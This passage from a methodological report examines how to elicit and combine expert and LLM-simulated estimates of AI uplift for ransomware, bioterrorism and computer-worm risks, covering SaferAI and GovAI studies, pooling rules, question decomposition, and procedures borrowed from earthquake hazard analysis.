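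### Simulated and human experts compared

Lorenz and Fritz also reran a study by Murray and colleagues in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that someone with AI help could develop working malicious software. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5 points. Because the panels disagreed so much, GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them doesn't show that its estimates are right.

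SaferAI, a research organisation, compared estimates from experts and a language model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts had estimated the effects of AI on ransomware attacks against smaller firms, with superforecasters leading their discussion. The team then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same estimates, using five personas and a single round. The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

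Those differences compound because expected harm is calculated by multiplying the figures together. If the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the human experts', its estimate of expected harm is an eighth of theirs. If each is 70% lower, the estimate is less than a thirtieth of theirs. In SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

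SaferAI concluded that the model may be underestimating the risk, but other models gave very different answers about the same kind of attack. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study and got these median estimates for an AI system that could solve the hardest test task.

| Panel | Number of attackers | Attempts per attacker each year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure, without AI | 10 | 200 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 |
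| Human experts | 30 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the humans and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. Both simulated panels mentioned much the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their reasons don't explain why Claude's figure is about 19 times GPT-5.1's. If an organiser used only one model to estimate open-ended quantities like these, the answer would depend largely on which model they chose.

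Simulated experts also make mistakes that humans are less likely to make. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one. But the human experts gave some odd answers too. One estimated that AI would reduce a risk factor to a third of its starting value, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

### Whether five personas are five experts

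Averaging helps mainly because people make different mistakes. Personas that run on one model share its training and are likely to share its mistakes. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the study of malicious software, replacing the five security personas with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimate by only 2 to 3 points.

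A standard formula shows how little such a panel can add. If n estimates have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

number of independent estimates they are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between personas is 0.8, five of them give as much information as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent estimates, and even a thousand would give less than 1.25 would. Five models from different developers with a correlation of 0.4 would give as much as about 1.9. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlations for uplift questions.

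Discussion among personas can also remove the only correct answer. In the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated how AI would change the $550,000. Four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth understood the question and answered $575,000. When the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, this persona dropped to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona that had read the question correctly kept its answer.

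Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Human experts would have been hard to reconvene for a reworded question, so simulated panels could help find ambiguous questions before the real panel meets. Lorenz and Fritz also recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of the first-round answers and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

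A virologist persona would also lack much tacit knowledge, however many rounds it took part in, because language models learn mostly from text, which often leaves it out. The virologist in the running example says 4% after watching beginners fail for years. A persona can repeat what virologists have written about such failures, but it has no observations of its own. Lorenz and Fritz tested their method on cybersecurity and ice sheets, so their results don't show how well it would work for laboratory skill.

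### Whether a model can judge AI fairly

If a company's model helps decide whether the company's next model is dangerous, the company's training could unintentionally bias the assessment in the new model's favour. The ransomware results don't show a consistent bias of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both come from Anthropic, but Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts and Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones. The two teams used different instructions as well as different models, so either difference could explain the gap.

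A model may also know little about the system it is judging, because its training ended before that system came out. When the researchers supplied up-to-date evidence, however, the average error was only slightly higher for Cybench agents whose results appeared after the models' training data ended than for all agents. For those later agents, it was 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.1.

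Hiding the name of the system under assessment to prevent favouritism would remove much of the information that the simulated experts rely on. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the agents and the tests, the correlation with true scores fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy. Organisers would do better to leave the names in, use models from several developers, and check whether each model gives lower uplift estimates for its own developer's systems than the others do.

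## Split the question so that each field answers its own part

Pooling rules, superforecasters and simulated panels all produce a single answer to the whole question, even though a virologist may know little about language models and an AI specialist may never have watched a beginner at a laboratory bench. Organisers could instead divide the question, asking AI specialists to estimate what the model can do and domain scientists to estimate what would follow from that, and then multiply the answers. Supporters expect much of the conflict to disappear, because experts would no longer have to guess about each other's subjects.

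### The 40% and the 4% in two parts

Suppose a novice can finish the laboratory task only if the model gives adequate guidance and the novice then succeeds with it. The organisers ask both experts about both conditions.

| Source of the estimates | Model gives adequate guidance | Novice then succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Virologist | 20% | 20% | 4% |
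| Each part from the relevant field | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The tenfold difference between the original answers is a fourfold disagreement about the model multiplied by a 2.5-fold disagreement about the novice. The organisers have good reason to use the AI specialist's 80% for the model if the virologist last tried a language model two years ago, and equally good reason to use the virologist's 20% for the novice if the AI specialist has never trained a beginner. Multiplying the two gives 16%.

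Weighting the two experts equally gives other results from the same four numbers. Averaging their two products gives 22%, and averaging each column before multiplying gives 50% × 35%, or 17.5%. Both calculations give the virologist's view of the model as much weight as the AI specialist's.

The simple product assumes that nobody succeeds without adequate guidance. In the laboratory trial described earlier, 5 of 76 novices without AI, or about 7%, finished the core tasks. If the same share would finish this task with poor guidance, the full calculation is

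share who finish = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 17%

The correction is small here because the AI specialist thinks poor guidance is unlikely. It is much larger for the virologist, whose own estimate would rise from 4% to almost 10%.

### When "adequate guidance" has two meanings

The split fails if the experts mean different things by "adequate guidance". Suppose the AI specialist counts guidance as adequate when it passes a written test, while the virologist also requires it to get a beginner past an unexpected failure. They might still agree that the model passes the written test 80% of the time and meets the stricter standard 20% of the time.

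The virologist's 20% chance of success applies only to guidance that meets the stricter standard. Only a quarter of the guidance that passes the written test is that good, so the correct calculation is

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 4%

Organisers who multiplied 80% by 20% would get 16%, which is four times as high as the virologist thinks it should be. They would also wrongly believe that the experts had disagreed about the model and that the calculation had settled the disagreement.

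To prevent this, organisers can define the boundary between the two parts as something both professions could observe. For example, they could collect 50 questions from real beginners and call the guidance adequate if virologists who don't know where the answers came from accept at least 45 of the model's answers. AI specialists could forecast whether the model would pass this test, and virologists could estimate how many novices would succeed with a model that passed. But virologists would still have to choose the questions and grade the answers, so the part about the model would need both fields.

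The second part is also a conditional forecast, which is hard to make when the expert considers the condition unlikely. A virologist who has seen only poor advice from language models has to imagine working with a good one. Showing the virologist examples of answers that would pass could help.

### Errors in a long chain

Two parts may be too few to describe a real attack, but each extra part adds another estimate that could be wrong, and small errors compound. If an attack has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. Raising the estimate for each step to 90% more than triples that figure, to 35%.

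How much the errors compound depends on whether they are in the same direction. If all ten estimates are 1.5 times too high, the product is about 58 times too high. If each is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, independently of the others, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 3.6. Experts from different fields may make different mistakes, which favours splitting the question by field. But if virologists answer eight of the ten parts and all underestimate how much AI helps, splitting the question further won't correct that bias.

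The steps can also be linked. If a model is good enough to help with the first step, it can probably help with the second. Two steps that each have a 50% chance of success will both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Organisers therefore need to ask for the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the earlier ones did.

Uncertainty also accumulates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that, as other researchers have found with safety arguments, high confidence in an overall conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every part. With ten independent parts, 90% confidence in the whole requires about 99% confidence in each. Murray and colleagues think they can still make confident overall statements by collecting a range for every part and running simulations that combine the ranges. That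 depends on experts giving wide enough ranges, and about three-quarters of the experts Cooke and colleagues examined would fail a calibration test.

### A pilot with one step of a cyberattack

In computer security, SaferAI has tried this approach more thoroughly than anyone else. Its first attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered a single step of a hypothetical attack by a criminal group on a large American company. Experts estimated the chance that the group would successfully develop and deploy its malware, assuming that it had completed the earlier steps and had full access to an AI model.

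The team described each imaginary model by the hardest Cybench hacking challenge it could solve. They measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours for the five tasks in the pilot. Experts received a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They estimated how that figure would change as the model could solve harder tasks.

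The organisers invited 20 people with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI, from universities, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left the two-hour online workshop halfway through. The researchers excluded another two who had misread the question, which left only five complete sets of answers. One listed participant was also a co-author of the study.

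The participants worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task. They spent half of that time reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it, and the rest revising it. On average, they thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

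The groups reached very different conclusions about the more capable models. These averages come from the individual second-round estimates for four of the tasks.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that the challenges are isolated puzzles, while real attacks involve many connected problems, and that using a model well is itself a rare skill. The groups never heard each other's arguments. For the 244-minute task, the gap between them grew from about 18 percentage points before discussion to 25 points afterwards, because one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%.

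The pilot is a small but useful test of the claim that splitting the question removes most of the conflict. Everyone was given the same description of what the model could do, so the AI specialists' part of the question was settled in advance. The experts still disagreed about what followed from it. There were so few of them that a single participant could have changed either group's average a lot. The organisers had chosen people who knew both fields and put colleagues from the same employer in different groups, so the disagreement wasn't between professions.

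Some of the gap probably came from unclear questions. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how much time the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. They also pointed out that a challenge can take a long time because it is tedious, which helps explain why Group A's estimate fell slightly between the second and third rows, though one of its members had also left by then. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that adding more hacking challenges wouldn't help, and that researchers should develop tests closer to real attacks, such as trials comparing people with and without AI.

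### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), covers nine types of attack, but its human experts worked only on the ransomware attacks described earlier. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study had no separate group of AI specialists.

The ransomware model had ten parts, including the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, several technical steps and the damage from a successful attack. For each part, the experts considered AI systems at five levels of ability, which meant up to 50 estimates. Each estimate had the IDEA protocol's four parts and the expert's reasons. The experts revised their answers after an online discussion led by superforecasters. SaferAI estimated that the process required about $10,000 and eight weeks for this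 one type of attack.

This design used test results instead of AI specialists. The cybersecurity experts estimated what would follow if an AI system could solve a particular task and every easier one, and the team then looked up which tasks current systems could solve. Real systems, however, can solve some hard tasks while failing easier ones. On BountyBench, a set of 47 real software flaws ranked by difficulty, the best agent the team knew of had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest. The team added these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The team acknowledges that this method is imperfect. An AI specialist could have described the agent's strengths more accurately, but the cybersecurity experts would then have had to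 answer a more complicated question.

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable, while the spread in probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. For one part of the attack, one expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability, which could mean that they saw no connection between the test and that part.

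The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means the expert was less certain when further from the group, and one near 0 means disagreeing made little difference. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

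A low score isn't necessarily a fault. The measure treats the experts as if they all had the same information, which would give anyone who disagrees with the rest a reason to doubt their own answer, but experts on a joint panel have different information. A virologist who has seen hundreds of beginners fail at one step may be right to give a low estimate with a narrow range, even if every AI specialist disagrees. The scores also don't measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

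### What the cybersecurity experts disagreed about

The experts' reasons help explain why quantities were so difficult to estimate. Some thought AI would make little difference to the number of attackers because technical skill isn't the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business. Criminal networks want deposits and trusted contacts, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known group. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Existing criminals might also switch to attacking smaller firms.

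The experts had a similar argument about the number of attempts. AI could take over the slow technical work, leaving time for many more attacks, but criminals might hold back to avoid attracting attention. The experts found this kind of behaviour hard to take into account. Criminologists or police investigators might know more about it than AI specialists or security engineers.

Some technical steps raised the same problem as the pilot. AI might raise the average success rate by helping weaker groups most, but any group capable of this type of attack already has considerable skill, and the weaker groups may carry out few of the attacks. The experts broadly agreed that a model that could solve only the easier test tasks would hardly help attackers get into a company's network, while one that could solve the hardest might bring their chance of success close to 100%. Some argued that gaining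 further access once inside depended more on how the victim had set up its defences than on the attacker's tools.

SaferAI combined these answers by expert rather than by field. Each run of its simulation uses one expert's estimates for every part of the attack, and the runs are divided equally among the experts. In the laboratory example, this would produce an average of 22%, because half the runs would use the AI specialist's two estimates and half would use the virologist's. No run would combine the AI specialist's 80% with the virologist's 20%. This method avoids mismatched definitions, because an expert who defines "adequate guidance" unusually still uses that definition consistently. However, it gives every expert's weaker estimates as much weight as their stronger ones.

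### Six factors for bioterrorism

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has published two models that divide a question into parts. The model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six factors to estimate the risk that one person or a group of up to five would cause an epidemic. Righetti rated the evidence for each factor but didn't assign the factors to different fields, so the fields in the middle column of this table are only suggestions.

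| Factor | Experts who could estimate it | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and money | Labour statisticians | High |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | Virologists | Low |
| Share able to overcome practical obstacles, including detection | Security specialists | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Terrorism researchers | Low |
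| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Virologists and epidemiologists | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | Epidemiologists | High |

To model AI's effect, Righetti supposes that a trial has found that AI can raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory procedure by 10 percentage points, and that expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the two probabilities overlap heavily, at 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%.

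Separating the factors shows why a large increase in skill can lead to a smaller increase in risk. The number of people able to carry out the technical part of an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the additional people don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one are less likely to try. A virologist asked only about laboratory skill would have no reason to consider how likely people are to try.

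Righetti used surveys for two purposes. One was to gather evidence on individual factors, which came from the survey of biology experts and superforecasters that produced the 0.3% and 1.5% figures mentioned earlier. For example, its participants thought that about 35% of people planning such an attack would keep going for three months and about 5% for a year. Past cases of terrorism suggested 46% to 58% for three months and 5% to 45% for a year. The estimate of persistence feeds into the estimate of laboratory success, since people who keep trying are more likely to succeed.

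In the other survey, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a sixfold increase close to Righetti's sevenfold one. However, they were reviewing Righetti's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

### Computer worms and hidden disagreement

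GovAI's second model is about computer worms, programs that spread between machines on their own. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) considered worms that destroy or lock up data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that these caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. The model's three main parts are how capable attackers are, how willing they are to release a worm, and how much damage it would do.

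The main obstacle for attackers is developing what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", an unusually powerful way to break into widely used software. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they and the Forecasting Research Institute asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop such an exploit in three months. Each wave of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents and, again, no separate group of AI specialists.

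Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways because they weren't sure their model was right. Multiplying the parts suggested that AI of this kind would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. They also asked respondents directly about the overall risk, and the answers suggested a three- to fivefold increase. The median expert, the median superforecaster and the two researchers broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but there was substantial disagreement about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

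Agreement on a total can hide this kind of disagreement, and splitting the question by field can then give a strange result. Suppose the AI specialist and the virologist both estimate that 16% of novices would succeed, but for opposite reasons.

| Source of the estimates | Model gives adequate guidance | Novice then succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Virologist | 20% | 80% | 16% |
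| Each part from the relevant field | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Both experts put the overall probability at 16%, but splitting the question raises it to 64%. The higher figure would be correct if both experts were right about their own subjects and used the same definitions. The increase could also occur because the AI specialist has a low standard for guidance and the virologist a high one. Organisers should investigate a result like this before publishing it.

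The worm survey also included a question that AI specialists should have answered. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would give hackers this much help, and the median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. They now think these forecasts, which predate Claude Mythos Preview, look conservative. They don't consider the threshold met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it. Halstead and Righetti could have asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the damage and people who follow AI progress to estimate the date.

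### How many fields to include

Both GovAI models need more than two kinds of expert. If the question were split only between AI specialists and virologists, either the organisers or the wrong experts would have to estimate whether anyone would attempt an attack and whether the authorities would stop it. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues similarly proposed including weapons experts and biodefence practitioners on biological panels.

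Dividing a panel more finely leaves fewer people to answer each question. If 12 people each answer only one of six parts, every part gets two estimates, and most of the benefit of averaging disappears. Having all 12 answer every part avoids this, but many of the estimates would come from people with little relevant knowledge. Organisers could ask everyone about every part and use only the relevant field's answers in the main calculation. The other answers would still help them find misunderstandings. If the AI specialists and the virologists differ fourfold about the model's guidance, the organisers know to check whether both groups used the same definition before multiplying the estimates.

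### Narrow questions or direct ones

One critic of SaferAI's work argued against dividing the question at all. In an online exchange with the team, the critic said organisers would get better estimates by describing an AI system in detail and asking cybersecurity experts how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts could then take account of whatever they thought important. For example, many more criminals might join in if attacks became very profitable, while growing losses would lead firms to improve their defences and might prompt governments or AI companies to step in. SaferAI's model leaves out these effects because it holds defences constant and treats its main factors as independent.

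The critic also questioned the value of agreement on narrow questions. Experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the parts. If the organisers choose the method themselves, they hide that disagreement inside a calculation that most of the experts might reject.

Members of the SaferAI team replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. The team cited a textbook that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which dividing a question improved the estimates, but acknowledged that those results might not apply to AI risk. They also argued that people who answer a broad question often picture different attacks, so their disagreement may not be about the facts. Narrow questions make it easier to tell whether it is. A model with separate parts also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide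 what to fix first.

The team conceded that it didn't know whether the gain from easier questions remains after the answers are multiplied. It agreed that modelling defences as fixed was a serious weakness, and said some experts had complained that the test tasks had little to do with the attack steps they were estimating. It hadn't yet had the time or money to use both kinds of question and check one against the other, but hoped to do so in future.

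Neither side has evidence from AI risk that would settle the matter. In the pilot, two of the nine participants misread even a fairly narrow question, which supports SaferAI's worry about different interpretations but also shows that narrow questions don't remove the problem. The worm study comes closest to a comparison because it used both methods. They gave results of a similar size, so the methods can be consistent, but nobody can yet say which was more accurate. The respondents had also read an earlier version of the report, which may have brought their answers closer together.

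A panel can ask both the direct question and the split questions, and use each to check the other. In the laboratory example, the organisers would first ask the virologist for a direct estimate and get 4%. They would then agree on a test for adequate guidance, ask the AI specialist how likely the model is to pass, and ask the virologist what share of novices would succeed if it did. If the answers were 80% and 20%, they could show the virologist the product, 16%, and ask why it is four times the direct estimate.

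The virologist might say the model is better than they had realised and accept 16%. Or they might stand by 4% because most novices would give up after a few early failures, a factor they hadn't considered when answering the narrow question. The organisers could then ask separately how many would keep going. If the virologist says one in four, the product of the three parts is 4%, and the AI specialist can say whether access to a patient, always-available model would lead more of them to continue.

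## Report the disagreement instead of merging it

Two experts may still disagree after follow-up questions because they explain the task differently. Suppose the AI specialist thinks novices fail mainly because they lack information, which a good model can supply, and the virologist thinks they fail because they lack practice, which it can't. The average of their estimates, 22%, doesn't match either explanation, and it doesn't tell a decision-maker what would help. If the AI specialist is right, a model that refuses to answer laboratory questions would prevent most of the successes. If the virologist is right, controls on equipment and hands-on training would matter more. Some researchers therefore advise panels to publish the separate estimates and the reasons for them.

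### Morgan's case against combining

Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many expert elicitations, often on climate and energy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he generally prefers to show the range of judgments. If experts use very different models of the science, a combined distribution may not represent what any of them thinks. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, similarly allows analysts to average estimates of a quantity when the experts share a model, but not to average incompatible models. It adds that weights make sense only if they reflect the experts' competence, and that nobody has a good way to measure this. Cooke would reply that seed questions measure it.

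Morgan objects most firmly to merging experts' estimates when they feed into a calculation whose output isn't proportional to its input. Suppose ten novices attempt the task independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99% on the AI specialist's estimate and 34% on the virologist's, an average of 66%. But if the organisers first average the two experts' estimates for a single novice, which gives 22%, and calculate from that, they get 92%. Running the calculation separately for each expert avoids this problem.

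Morgan picks experts to cover every major perspective in a field, not to represent how many people hold each one. PBL warns that a view's popularity among experts isn't the probability that it is correct. If nine AI specialists say 40% and three virologists say 4%, that doesn't make 40% three times as likely to be right.

To find out why experts differ, Morgan usually brings along a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation in the field to protect. The researcher points out when an answer conflicts with published work. Some experts had forgotten the work and change their answer. More often they know the work but distrust it, perhaps because of how another group calibrated an instrument. On an uplift panel, the researcher could ask the AI specialist about the laboratory trial in which AI made no clear difference. The AI specialist might reply that the models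 used in the trial are now out of date, which would be more informative to readers than the 40% alone.

Separate estimates still need to be numbers. Morgan reports that when members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put probabilities on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could describe varied among them by a factor of about 10,000. Readers would therefore learn very little from a report that some experts consider large uplift "likely".

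Morgan also doubts that anyone can predict some of the things panels ask about. People can know a great deal about a subject without being able to forecast it, and Morgan thinks this matters more for questions about human behaviour than for questions about well-tested science. Estimates of how many cell cultures survive a procedure are relatively safe, estimates of whether beginners give up after three failures are less so, and estimates of how many people would attempt an attack are much more doubtful. If nobody can predict the number of attackers, reporting ten separate guesses is no better than reporting their average. A panel would do better to say that it has no usable estimate and show how the total risk changes under different assumptions.

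Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) recommends asking experts only when the best available research is not enough to support a timely decision. It argues that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research.

### A threshold of 2% or 5%

Separate estimates also show whether a disagreement affects the decision. In *Technical Uncertainty in Quantitative Policy Analysis*, Morgan, Morris and colleagues (1984) used air pollution from coal-fired power stations to explore how much a study's conclusions depend on which expert one asks. The experts gave similar estimates of what happened to the sulphur as the plume travelled, so the choice of expert hardly mattered for that part of the problem.

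Suppose an AI company must add safeguards if the share of novices who can finish the laboratory task with its model is above a threshold. The table shows whether the company would have to add safeguards under each estimate.

| Threshold | AI specialist (40%) | Virologist (4%) | Arithmetic mean (22%) | Odds-based pool (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
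| 20% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 50% | No | No | No | No |

If the threshold is 2%, both experts call for safeguards, and the company can add them without resolving the disagreement. If it is 5%, the virologist would not call for them, but someone who saw only the pooled figures would think the case for safeguards was clear. If it is 20%, the answer depends on which averaging rule the organisers chose.

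The experts' disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold is between 4% and 40%. In that range, a laboratory trial could show which expert's answer to follow. Outside it, a trial would change the decision only if both experts were wrong in the same direction.

### Advocates and evaluators in earthquake studies

Earthquake specialists have a procedure that takes rival models seriously and still gives a regulator a result it can use. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors later asked the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better approach. In 1997, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that such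 differences came from how people ran the studies rather than from technical matters.

The committee wanted each study to represent the range of legitimate interpretations of the evidence in the whole informed community, and to report how credible each one was. It didn't expect experts to agree on one correct interpretation. It therefore separated the role of arguing for a model from the role of judging all the models. The same person can do both at different stages, but everyone must know which role that person is playing.

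The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describe three workshops for a large study. At the first, a team of evaluators identifies the important issues and the available data. At the second, "proponent" experts defend competing models while the evaluators question them. The evaluators then build their own model of the hazard, and at the third workshop an independent review panel challenges a preliminary version.

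Evaluators have to criticise every model, including any they developed themselves, and the team's leader must remove a member who repeatedly takes sides and won't stop. The evaluators then become integrators, who give each credible model a weight and justify it in writing. They exclude models they can't defend, instead of giving them a token weight to look inclusive. This produces a probability distribution with a best estimate, upper and lower limits, and a spread of probability around the estimate. The team takes responsibility for the distribution, and the review panel checks that the team considered all the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons.

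A SSHAC study does merge the models in the end, but it doesn't give a model more weight just because more of the invited experts support it, as an equal average would. Readers can also see which models went into the result and why.

The table shows how the roles could carry over to an uplift panel. The last column is a hypothetical application of the procedure.

| Role | Earthquake study | Uplift panel |
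|---|---|---|
| Proponent | Defends a particular model | An AI specialist who argues from test scores, and a virologist who argues from beginners' failures |
| Resource expert | Provides data and answers questions about it | People who ran the model's tests or a laboratory trial |
| Evaluator and integrator | Judges all the models and builds the final distribution | A small team from both fields, with no stake in the model's release |
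| Peer reviewer | Checks the evidence, reasons and procedure | Independent AI specialists and biologists |

In the running example, the evaluators would ask both proponents to explain the results of the existing laboratory trial. If they found the virologist's explanation more convincing but accepted that newer AI models could do better, they might give the virologist's model a weight of 70% and the AI specialist's 30%. The mean would then be about 15%. The published distribution would still have one peak near 4% and another near 40%, so readers could see that 15% was an unlikely outcome.

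The earthquake guidelines also address the risk that evaluators who know what level of shaking a power plant's design can withstand will unconsciously adjust their model to keep the estimated hazard below it. The guidelines recommend showing early results only relative to a reference case, so that evaluators can see what matters most without seeing the actual hazard level. An uplift panel could do the same, so that nobody would know whether the preliminary estimate was above the threshold for safeguards.

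The procedure has serious limits. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show that a study has captured the right range, so confidence depends on the quality of the process and the reviewers' endorsement. Experts' usual overconfidence can still make the range too narrow. The procedure is also expensive. Budnitz and colleagues had in mind important projects that could spend a million dollars or more, and they wanted results that would stay stable for a reasonable period, but AI companies release new models every few months. An uplift panel would probably need one of the smaller versions of the procedure, which keep the same basic features with fewer people, and a standing team to update its estimates for each new model.

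### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. The brief is about AI catastrophes in general, but its tools could also help with uplift.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But we know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars. Lohn calls this upper limit of 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides.

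To apply this to an expert's view, an analyst divides it into evidence for an outcome (C), evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I):

C + N + I = 1

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, or evidence for a catastrophe, of 0.05%. The worried group would arrive at 25% if it put the evidence against a catastrophe at 0.15%, and the sceptics would arrive at 0.1% if they put it at 49.95%. The two groups would then agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody can tell whether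 the groups meant this, because they weren't asked.

The extra questions could be valuable on an uplift panel. Suppose the organisers ask two virologists whether more than 5% of novices would finish the task. Both put the evidence for this at 10%. The first has never seen a beginner use the latest model and puts the evidence against at 30%, which leaves plausibility at 70%. The second has watched a whole class try it and puts the evidence against at 80%, which leaves plausibility at 20%. In an ordinary survey, both might give a best guess that 4% of novices would finish, but a decision-maker has much more reason to pay for a trial after hearing from the first.

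Lohn also describes ways to combine experts' answers, but these are less helpful. If we treat the 40% and 4% in the running example as each expert's confidence that a particular novice will finish, an analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 60% and 96% are evidence that the novice will fail or just ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
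| Evidence against | Dempster's rule | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Evidence against | Yager's rule | 1.6% | 42.4% |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 14% | 14% |
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 42.4% | 100% |

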